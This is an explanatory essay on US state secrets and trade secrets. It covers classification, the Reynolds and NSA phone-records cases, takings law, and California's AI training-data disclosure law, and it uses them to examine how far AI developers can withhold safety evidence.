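# Trade secrets, state secrets and the accountability of AI developers

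## What state secrets and trade secrets are

The law protects some information that governments and companies refuse to publish. A state secret is information a government withholds because its release would harm national security. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Both have good uses. Publishing a list of informants can get people killed, and a firm forced to publish its recipe may never recover the cost of developing it.

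Secrecy becomes a problem when the holder of the secret also makes decisions that affect other people. An agency puts someone under surveillance, or a company puts a product on sale, and when outsiders ask for the reasons, it replies that the evidence exists but must stay hidden. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the reasons are good. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in this position whenever they release a model, because they run many of the safety tests themselves and largely decide how much of the results to publish. How far they can be compared with intelligence agencies depends first on the law behind each kind of secrecy.

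### State secrets: the US classification system

In the United States, the rules for state secrets come mostly from presidents. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first classification order in March 1940, relying on a 1938 statute about the security of military installations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, nothing in that statute's legislative history suggests that Congress expected it to lead to a classification system. Congress has mostly left the rules to presidents since then. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026).

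The current order is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which has remained in force through three changes of president. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that supervises classification, still named it as the source of the rules, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

Classified information is information that an official has marked secret under these rules, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. The official must have original classification authority, which belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others who have been given it in writing. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, and scientific matters relating to national security. The official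 must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The government must also own, produce or control the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. A company's own test results therefore cannot be classified unless an agency commissioned them or has taken control of them.

The Obama administration's order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified. Each classified document must carry the classifier's identity, a short reason for the classification and a date or event for release.

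In practice, classification falls well short of this standard. In 2017, the last year with a government-wide count, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A derivative decision applies an existing marking to a new document, and the person making it needs no classification authority. ISOO stopped publishing the count because the agencies' data were poor. In an August 2026 notice, the Air Force admitted to high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

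Classification is supposed to end, so the official sets a date or event for release at the outset. The default is ten years if no earlier date is possible, and the official can extend it to 25. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at 25 years unless an agency secures an exemption, with further cut-offs at 50 and 75 years. The identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer. Leaked information remains classified, even if newspapers have published it, until an authorized official releases it.

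To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is a government decision that they may have access. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The order defines that need as serving a "lawful and authorized governmental function", so wanting to know whether the government is behaving well does not qualify.

Under the order, an employee who leaks can lose their pay, their job or their access to classified information. Prison sentences come from statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, under which a person who passes national defence information to someone not entitled to it faces up to ten years. Officials who deliberately or negligently overclassify can face the same administrative sanctions as leakers, but no equivalent of the Espionage Act applies to them. This gives an official who is unsure about a document a reason to classify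 it.

People who already hold classified information may challenge its classification, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document for release if they describe it well enough for the agency to find. Appeals go to an interagency panel of senior officials, including representatives of the National Archives, the Justice Department and the Defense Department. The panel's rulings bind every agency, and only the President can reverse them. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office reported that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline.

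All of these reviewers work for the executive branch, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Outside checks come from judges and the congressional intelligence committees. The Supreme Court has said that the President's power to classify "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant", but has also suggested that Congress could write its own procedures (both quoted in IT Law Wiki's *Executive Order*). Senior officials can also have wide discretion to declassify. In July 2026 President Trump said that his acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). A former official warned that this could expose cyber exploits and put foreign relationships at risk.

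### Trade secrets

The owner of information decides that it is a trade secret by treating it as one. No official has to approve this, and the owner does not have to file an application, register the information or give a reason.

American courts developed trade secret law state by state, and nearly every state has since adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute from 1979. Congress made trade secret theft a federal crime in 1996. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue in federal court and left state laws in place (Kilic, 2024, *Into Uncharted Waters*).

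Information must meet two legal requirements to be a trade secret. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, such as access controls and confidentiality agreements, which are contracts that forbid a person or firm to share another's non-public information. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means.

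Trade secret law protects the owner only against certain ways of obtaining the information. The U.S. Code (2021) lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means. It expressly excludes reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made) and independent derivation. A competitor who buys the product and takes it apart does not break trade secret law, though a licence agreement may still forbid it. Two companies can also develop the same secret independently without knowing it.

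A patent holder publishes an invention and in return gets exclusive rights for about twenty years. The owner of a trade secret does not have to publish it, and the right lasts until the information becomes generally known. The right ends even if a thief disclosed the information, though the owner can still sue the thief. Companies therefore fight hard to prevent publication, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property for which the government may owe compensation if it publishes them.

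Leaking can also be a crime. According to the law-firm guide *Theft of Trade Secrets*, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, the same maximum as the main Espionage Act offences, and fines of up to three times the secret's value. But prosecutors must show that the thief meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner. That fits an engineer who takes files to a rival much better than one who takes them to a newspaper.

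Nobody checks a trade secret claim in advance, and often the first real examination comes when the parties argue about it in court. Until then, as Hattingh (2025) argues in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, a firm has every incentive to treat a doubtful claim as a good one. Firms have claimed secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures and the software that courts use in sentencing. Kilic attributes the breadth of these claims partly to creative corporate lawyers, and finds that asserting a trade secret has become easier than disputing one.

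### What an AI company can claim

The most obvious candidates for trade secrets at an AI company are its training algorithms and its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Hattingh adds model architecture, training data, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), computing resources, research ideas and business strategy. Knowledge of what does not work also qualifies, since a competitor who hears of a failed experiment can avoid repeating it. Even the fact that a company is pursuing or has reached some capability can be a trade secret.

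Much safety evidence falls under the same test, because a testing procedure is a method and methods are a standard kind of trade secret. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which rivals could copy once they heard the basic idea. The developer could then, in good faith, remove the entire procedure from a document meant to tell the public how it tests its models. The conflict is sharper when safety work fails. The knowledge that a technique for controlling a model has failed is valuable to rivals, because they can avoid trying it themselves, and it is also what a regulator would most want to know.

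A trade secret's value has to come from competitors not knowing it, so a report that would merely embarrass the company should not qualify. The company can still keep such a report hidden, because it has no duty to publish it unless a law says otherwise, and the employees who know about it have usually signed confidentiality agreements, which tend to cover all kinds of non-public information.

Sharing may also harm companies less than they fear. Levine, in *Trade Secrets with Secrets*, argues that disclosing information about an AI system need not reveal its inner workings the way disclosing a voting machine's code or a fracking fluid's formula would, yet it can still help outsiders select and test systems. But documents that pose less risk to the owner because they do not explain the model also tell outsiders less. Hattingh thinks that outsiders may sometimes need databases or the weights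 themselves, which companies are least willing to share.

One company can hold both kinds of secret. ExecutiveGov reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight firms, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks. A June 2026 executive order has the National Security Agency assess the cyber abilities of private models against a classified benchmark. Hickok (2026) notes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that some of the models' own developers may lack the clearance to see that benchmark.

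### The two regimes compared

| | Classified information | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares it secret | An official with classification authority | The owner |
| On what ground | Expected damage to national security, within eight listed categories | Economic value that depends on secrecy, plus reasonable steps to keep it |
| For how long | Until a date or event set at the start, usually within 25 years; exemptions can extend it | As long as it stays secret |
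| Who must be told | ISOO, which can inspect agencies; the intelligence committees of Congress, on intelligence activities | Nobody, unless a particular law or a court requires confidential disclosure (giving the secret to a body that must not publish it) |
| Who can overrule | Superiors, ISOO, the appeals panel and finally the President | A court, once someone brings a case; a regulator, where a statute allows it |
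| What a leak costs | The leaker risks job, clearance and up to ten years in prison; the information stays classified | The leaker risks damages, and prison for theft that benefits someone else; the owner can lose the right |

The comparison between AI companies and intelligence agencies is limited because no elected body oversees the companies, the companies profit from their secrets, and they use contracts where the state uses security clearances.

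Voters elect the President, who heads the classification system, and the members of Congress who oversee the agencies. The head of an AI company answers to a board and investors. Congress can question and subpoena companies, but no committee routinely receives their secrets. Questioning some companies may also get harder, because in November 2026 the White House told federal contractors to report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration deems privileged, or risk losing their contracts (Wakeman, 2026, *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*). AI companies that sell to the Pentagon are federal contractors, so the rule presumably applies to them.

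State secrets and trade secrets also differ in motive. The Obama administration's order forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition, while a company's advantage over competitors is the legal ground for a trade secret. Officials have their own reasons to hide things, as the record of overclassification shows, but an agency does not lose sales when a report comes out badly. A company may, and the people who decide what to redact from its documents before publication work for the company. A company can also gain by showing strong safety results to customers and investors, but it has less commercial reason to publish weak ones.

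State secrets and trade secrets also differ in who can inspect them. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) can visit an agency and demand reports from it, and an agency that wants to withhold particular material must justify this to the President in writing. An outside evaluator, meaning an organisation separate from the developer that tests its models or examines its practices, usually works under a contract that sets what it can see and publish, and the developer can decline to sign. The difference is smaller for people outside government. Clearance holders also sign nondisclosure agreements, and the executive branch decides who has a need to know, so it can exclude an unwelcome reader about as easily as a company can.

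Some of these differences leave companies more exposed than agencies. Nobody outside the government can test whether a surveillance programme works as officials claim, but anyone with access to a released AI model can probe it, and trade secret law does not forbid them to learn from it that way. Requiring companies to disclose more also avoids a dispute over the President's constitutional powers, although it may lead to a claim for compensation. However, outsiders can test a model only after the company has released it. They cannot test a model that the company runs only for its own staff, or see the test results that persuaded managers to approve a release.

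Employees who know an organisation's secrets can leave. A former intelligence officer still has secrecy duties, backed by criminal law, after retiring. A former AI researcher can criticise the company in public, use general skills at a competitor and, under an immunity in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities in confidence. The researcher must still consider any confidentiality agreement the company required, and the cost of defending a lawsuit over it.

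## Two tests of secret government claims: an air crash report and NSA phone records

Outsiders can rarely check what a government says about its secrets. They could in two American cases, because the Air Force later declassified a report it had withheld and a contractor leaked a secret court order. In a lawsuit over an air crash, the Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy although no judge had read the report. In the dispute over phone records collected by the National Security Agency (NSA), an oversight board read the classified files and rejected much of what officials had said about them.

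### The crash report

On 6 October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire in flight and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew members and three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government under the Tort Claims Act, which allows people to claim damages for the negligence of federal employees. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

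The Air Force refused, relying at first on its own regulations about internal documents. When the judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force filed a formal claim of privilege, stating that the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that disclosure would seriously hamper national security. He offered to let the widows question the surviving crew about everything except classified matters, but they did not accept.

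The judge then ordered the government to show him the documents so that he could decide whether they contained secrets. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proven. He awarded the widows about $500,000 each in 2008 dollars, according to the ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*. An appeals court agreed with him.

The Supreme Court reversed the award by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The decision still governs the state secrets privilege, the government's right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether the claim fits the circumstances. If they show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets, the judge should accept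 the claim without reading the evidence, even in private. The judge should examine the claim more closely when the other side badly needs the evidence, but no degree of need outweighs a real military secret.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges could not abandon control of evidence to the "caprice of executive officers". But he accepted the government's secrecy claim in this case because the plane carried secret equipment, the country was preparing for war, and the widows could have questioned the crew instead. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the Court would have done better to uphold the damages or have a judge read the report in private, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

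Only the government can claim or waive the privilege, so an AI company cannot use it to protect its own documents. But the government can claim it in a lawsuit against a company. It did so when men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, saying it had helped the CIA fly them to countries where they were tortured. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit, concluding that it could not go on without risking the disclosure of state secrets.

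### Was the Air Force's claim false?

The widows settled for 75% of the original award. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its accident reports, and ordered a copy of the one on the crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the families said the report showed no link between the secret project and the crash. Investigators had found errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. The Air Force had also failed to fit heat shields that its own technical orders required. The report mentioned secret electronic gear but did not describe it.

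In 2003 the families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, and it refused. They then sued in a lower court for the rest of the original award, arguing that Air Force officials had deceived the judges. They lost, and the Third Circuit upheld the decision in *Herring v. United States* (2005).

To overturn a judgment that old, the families had to prove intentional fraud on the court, and their accusation amounted to one of perjury. The appeals judges therefore asked whether the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as true. The Secretary had warned against revealing the plane's "mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The judges took "its" to refer to the bomber as well as the equipment, and noted that the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s. On that reading, the claim covered how the B-29 worked, which the accident report discussed.

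The judges decided only that the claim could have been honest, without ruling that the report contained real secrets. In a footnote they listed details that might have been sensitive, such as the name of the electronics squadron and the project's need for a plane that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. They reasonably added that judges could hardly know what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. But the Air Force could have redacted those details and released the pages about the engine fire, and a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have ordered it to do so.

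The basis of the claim had also changed. In 1953 the Supreme Court mainly worried that the report would refer to the secret equipment, while in 2005 the Third Circuit justified the claim by the secrecy of the bomber itself. The Air Force benefited because its original statement was vague and no judge had compared it with the report when the widows sued.

### The secret phone records programme

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001, on President George W. Bush's authority alone. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. In 2006 the government moved the programme under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all phone records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find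 the few that mattered.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted this argument. Its members are federal judges who consider surveillance requests in secret, and at that time they normally heard only the government's side. The court's order, renewed about every 90 days, required certain phone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records, which the agency kept for five years. Analysts could start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism.

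The judges depended on the NSA to tell them whether it followed this rule. In January 2009 the Justice Department told them that it had not. For more than two years the NSA had compared incoming records with an alert list on which about nine in ten numbers had not met the test. For several months, Judge Reggie Walton made the agency seek the court's approval for individual searches, but the public heard nothing about it. The court's first opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed bulk collection came in August 2013, after the leak.

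Congress also knew something about the programme. The Senate and House set up intelligence committees in the 1970s, after investigations into abuses by the CIA and other agencies, and these committees receive classified briefings that other members usually do not. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the Justice Department prepared a classified paper for all members to read. In 2011 the House committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House, so many newly elected members voted without seeing it.

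Committee members who objected could not explain why in public. Senator Ron Wyden warned in May 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules barred him from describing that interpretation. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not correct it in public. Clapper later apologised for the answer.

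On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records daily. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked it. Two weeks later the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the House intelligence committee that the agency's surveillance had helped to prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events, a number officials soon gave as 54.

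The number covered both the phone records programme and a separate one under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. When Senator Patrick Leahy questioned him in public in October 2013, Alexander agreed that not all 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States.

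### How the oversight board tested the claim

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent agency within the executive branch that weighs counterterrorism against civil liberties, as its chairman explained in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). It has up to five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may come from one party. Members have security clearances and a legal right to see agency records. They cannot issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) and must ask the Attorney General to issue one to anyone outside the executive branch.

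The Senate confirmed Medine, the Board's first full-time chairman, only in May 2013, so the Board had barely begun work when Snowden leaked the order. According to Free Government Information, thirteen senators then asked the Board for an unclassified report that would let Congress and the public debate the programmes.

PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examined the 12 of the 54 cases in which the phone records had played a part. The Board obtained classified details of each and looked at whether investigators had learned anything important from the records that they did not already know or could not have found another way.

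It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome, and knew of no case in which the phone records had led directly to discovering an unknown plot or disrupting an attack. The records had mainly been useful for providing extra leads on people already under suspicion and for showing that some foreign plots had no American connection. The FBI could usually get the same information with ordinary legal orders.

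The strongest example of the programme's usefulness was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver. A jury had convicted him of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. The Board accepted that the phone records had arguably helped to identify him, but he had not been planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A federal appeals court that reviewed the classified file in his case wrote in 2020 that if officials had given the impression that the phone records played an important part, that impression was inconsistent with the file.

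Three of the Board's five members also concluded that the programme was illegal. Section 215 covered records relevant to a particular investigation, but the NSA was collecting nearly all phone records in case they proved useful later. The statute let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of the report, the programme also broke the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which limits when phone companies may give customer records to the government. The majority recommended ending the programme.

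Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook disagreed because they thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable. Brand also argued that a programme could be worth having even if it had not yet prevented an attack. The White House defended the legality of the phone records programme too, pointing out that surveillance court judges had approved it 36 times in seven years, according to Transcend Media Service's *US Government Privacy Board Says NSA Bulk Collection of Phone Data Is Illegal*.

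Brand's argument about future risks is reasonable, and no review of past cases can refute it. But officials had defended the programme by citing its record, which the Board could check. The 36 approvals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the judges heard only one side and published no reasoning for most of that time.

The Board published its findings without waiting for another agency to agree with them. Both houses of Congress held hearings on the findings within three weeks, and Board members' written answers to senators appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2014). The Board could write this openly because the government had declassified much about the programme after the leak. Otherwise it would have had to leave out whatever remained classified, and the public report might have contained very little.

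### The 2015 ruling and the USA FREEDOM Act

Before the leak, people who suspected that the government was monitoring them had trouble suing. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. The order that Snowden leaked solved this problem for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, because it was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary that the order named.

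In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for the ACLU. The judges held that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection, because the word "relevant" would set no limit if it covered every phone record. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. They also did not order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks.

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015. It banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could ask the companies for particular records after the surveillance court approved a search term. The act also required the court to appoint outside lawyers in important cases and the government to review significant rulings for release.

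Under a 2024 law, the outside lawyers comment on the government's yearly request to run Section 702, and their arguments led the court to limit when the NSA can identify Americans while vetting travellers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). The NSA shut down the smaller phone records programme by early 2019. The Board later found that the programme had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

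### Which powers worked, and when

Security clearances were necessary but not enough to produce public accountability. The surveillance court's judges and the intelligence committees saw classified material about the programme for years. The judges acted on the violations they learned of, but they had approved the programme and worked in secret. The committee members could not tell voters what they knew. The Board could also read the files, but it had never approved the programme, and its job was to report to the public.

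The Board had little need for subpoenas in the phone records case because it already had a right to the documents. The trial judge in the crash case had a similar power, and when the government refused to hand over the report, he penalized it by deciding the negligence question against it. The Supreme Court removed that penalty, so the government could withhold the report without losing the case.

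Congress could also have stopped funding bulk collection, but an amendment to do so failed in the House in July 2013 by 205 votes to 217. The expiry date in Section 215 proved more useful, because the programme's supporters could not block a reform bill without letting the power lapse. But Congress had renewed the section when it faced similar deadlines in 2010 and 2011, and most voters and many members of Congress did not know what those renewals covered.

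The courts, Congress and the Board all had the necessary powers before June 2013, at least on paper. The programme ended only after a contractor illegally disclosed it, which allowed outsiders to debate it and challenge it in court.

### The Board and the inspectors general since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Board that tested the 54 cases, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as its only member. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a district judge ruled in their favour in May 2025. According to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025), the government appealed, and the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the removal of a Federal Trade Commission member.

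In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not stop the President from dismissing the heads of agencies that hold significant executive power (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*, 2026). LeBlanc and Felten can argue that the Board only investigates and advises. But the law that created it does not expressly protect members from dismissal, so they have to infer that protection from other provisions. They point out that Congress gave members fixed terms and deleted a line saying that they served at the President's "pleasure" (MLex, *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control*, 2025). Their lawyer told the appeals court on 17 November 2026 that Congress also moved the Board out of the President's own office (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

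In April 2026, shortly before Congress was due to vote on renewing Section 702, PCLOB staff released the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which largely praised the programme. The staff reported that FBI searches for information on Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that 98.5% of searches followed the newest rules.

These figures may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check the classified evidence, and civil liberties groups questioned the findings, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In 2014 readers could see that members of both parties had read the files, and could compare the majority's reasoning with the dissents. The 2026 report offers no such comparison because the watchdog had only one member.

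Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026 after a dispute over whether officials should need a warrant to look at Americans' communications. Collection continued because the law allows it until the surveillance court's yearly approval runs out, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The court had given that approval in March. In April the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee were still pressing the government to finish reviewing material from the court for release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*. Members of Congress were again debating a surveillance law while a relevant court ruling remained secret, more than a decade after the USA FREEDOM Act.

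Inspectors general have also lost some of their independence. They audit and investigate government agencies from the inside and report to both Congress and the agency head. They can see far more than outsiders, but they can only recommend changes. For one review of how the FBI used Section 215, the Justice Department's inspector general's office examined more than 10,000 documents. The office was following up on its recommendations from March 2008, and it examined new privacy procedures dated March 2013.

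In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, so their successors know that even an illegal dismissal can stand.

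## Compelled publication: pesticide data, cigarette ingredients and AI training data

The President can declassify a government secret without paying anyone, but a company's trade secret is private property, which the government may take for public use only if it pays, under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. Lawyers call government seizure or destruction of property a taking. Compelled publication, a legal duty to make information public, can be a taking because a trade secret stops being property once competitors know it. Companies have used this argument against laws on pesticide studies, cigarette ingredients and, since December 2025, the data that developers use to train AI models.

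### Pesticide studies: Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

A pesticide maker must register a product with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it in the United States, and must submit studies of the product's effects on health and the environment. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to rely on one company's studies when considering a rival's application, and to disclose health and safety data to the public. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on such studies, argued that both changes took its trade secrets.

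The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property under the Constitution. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and its value depends on keeping it from others.

But the Court protected only some of Monsanto's studies, depending on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each one. Between October 1972 and September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute barred the EPA from disclosing them. Monsanto had relied on that promise, so breaking it could be a taking. From October 1978, the statute set out how the EPA could use and publish companies' data, so those that applied for registration accepted these terms in exchange for permission to sell. Monsanto also lost on its studies from before October 1972, because the government had not yet promised secrecy.

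The Court let the 1978 law stand even for the years in which Monsanto had been promised secrecy. The Constitution forbids takings only when they are uncompensated, and the law required competitors who relied on Monsanto's studies to offer payment. An arbitrator would set the price if the two sides could not agree. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, recommends that lawmakers copy this arrangement for AI and avoid promising secrecy for information that officials may later need to publish. Some legal scholars doubt that this advice is enough, because the Supreme Court limits the government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in return for a licence.

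The Court also distinguished between losing an advantage over competitors and losing customers. If published data revealed a pesticide's harmful side effects and people stopped buying it, the maker would have no claim, because the loss would come from buyers knowing more about the product. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not demand compensation just because a published safety report put customers off.

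### Cigarette ingredients: Philip Morris v. Reilly

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to tell state health officials what they added to each brand of cigarettes. The state could publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies sued, saying that publication would let competitors copy their recipes. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck the law down.

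The court thought that the tobacco companies could reasonably expect secrecy because, as Hattingh explains, American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. Massachusetts had never promised them secrecy, so the pesticide case had seemed to favour the state.

The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication would wipe out the whole value of a secret recipe, and that a rule with this effect is a taking without any further balancing. The other thought that this "total wipeout" rule applied only to land, and relied instead on a three-part test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). Under that test, a court considers how much value the owner loses, whether the new rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, and the character of the government's action. The third part is roughly about whether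 the action is more like an ordinary seizure of property or a general rule for the public's benefit, though Musser calls its meaning "often mysterious".

Musser knows of no other case of a court invalidating an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The ruling does not bind courts in California, and it is a weaker precedent because the judges disagreed on the reasoning. It still worries supporters of AI transparency, because the court protected secrets about a deadly product even though the state wanted to publish them for health reasons. The lack of any compensation scheme also weakened Massachusetts's case, but legislators can include one when they draft a new law.

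### California's training data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used to develop it. The summary must cover twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes from the judge's opinion. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets and give the types of data points and their number, which can be a range. They must state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. They must also say whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, and when they collected and first used them.

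The law covers models released since January 2022. It exempts some systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence, but has no exemption for trade secrets. It also does not define how detailed a "high-level" summary must be. According to LawAI, a research institute, the Attorney General had issued no guidance and the law had no enforcement provision of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition.

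OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published its own short summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued, however, that full compliance would require it to disclose much more.

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments against the law. The first is that publishing data sources would take valuable property without compensation, because developers spend heavily on finding good data, especially from sources that competitors do not use. The second is that forcing the company to describe its data would violate its right to free speech. The third is that the law is vague, so developers would have to disclose too much to be sure of complying.

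xAI argued that the law took its secrets outright, so no balancing of interests was necessary, and also made a weaker takings argument under the *Penn Central* test. Before the judge ruled, Hattingh (2026) doubted both arguments in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. He accepted that xAI probably had valuable secrets about training data, but did not think that a summary would reveal them. A developer with a new method for filtering data can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. If summaries like those from OpenAI and Anthropic were enough to comply with the law, he thought, it would be very unusual for that level of detail to count as a trade secret.

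xAI's rivals face the same competition and still complied, which is evidence against xAI. But each company decided how much detail to give in its summary, and no court has ruled on whether those summaries satisfy the law. The same information could also be worth more to one developer than to another.

### Why the judge refused to block the law

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended AB 2013 while the lawsuit continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker's commentary *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the ruling did not settle whether the law was constitutional.

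xAI did win the argument over whether it could sue at all. California said that the company had not yet suffered any harm. Judge Bernal disagreed, because xAI had published less than the law might require and the state would not promise to leave it alone, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

xAI lost on its takings argument because it had not said what its secrets were. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But xAI had mostly described general industry practice. It admitted that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it had a distinctive way of cleaning them. The judge criticised its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals"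 (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

This part of the ruling is narrow. Another developer, or xAI itself with better evidence, could identify a particular dataset, explain why competitors would want to know about it, and get a different result. Judge Bernal did not decide how valuable a secret must be, or how to weigh the public's interest in seeing it against the owner's loss.

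The free speech argument came closer to succeeding. When a state dictates what people must say, American courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive, but they are more lenient about commercial speech. Judge Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they would help people choose between AI products. For instance, a doctor might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on medical data.

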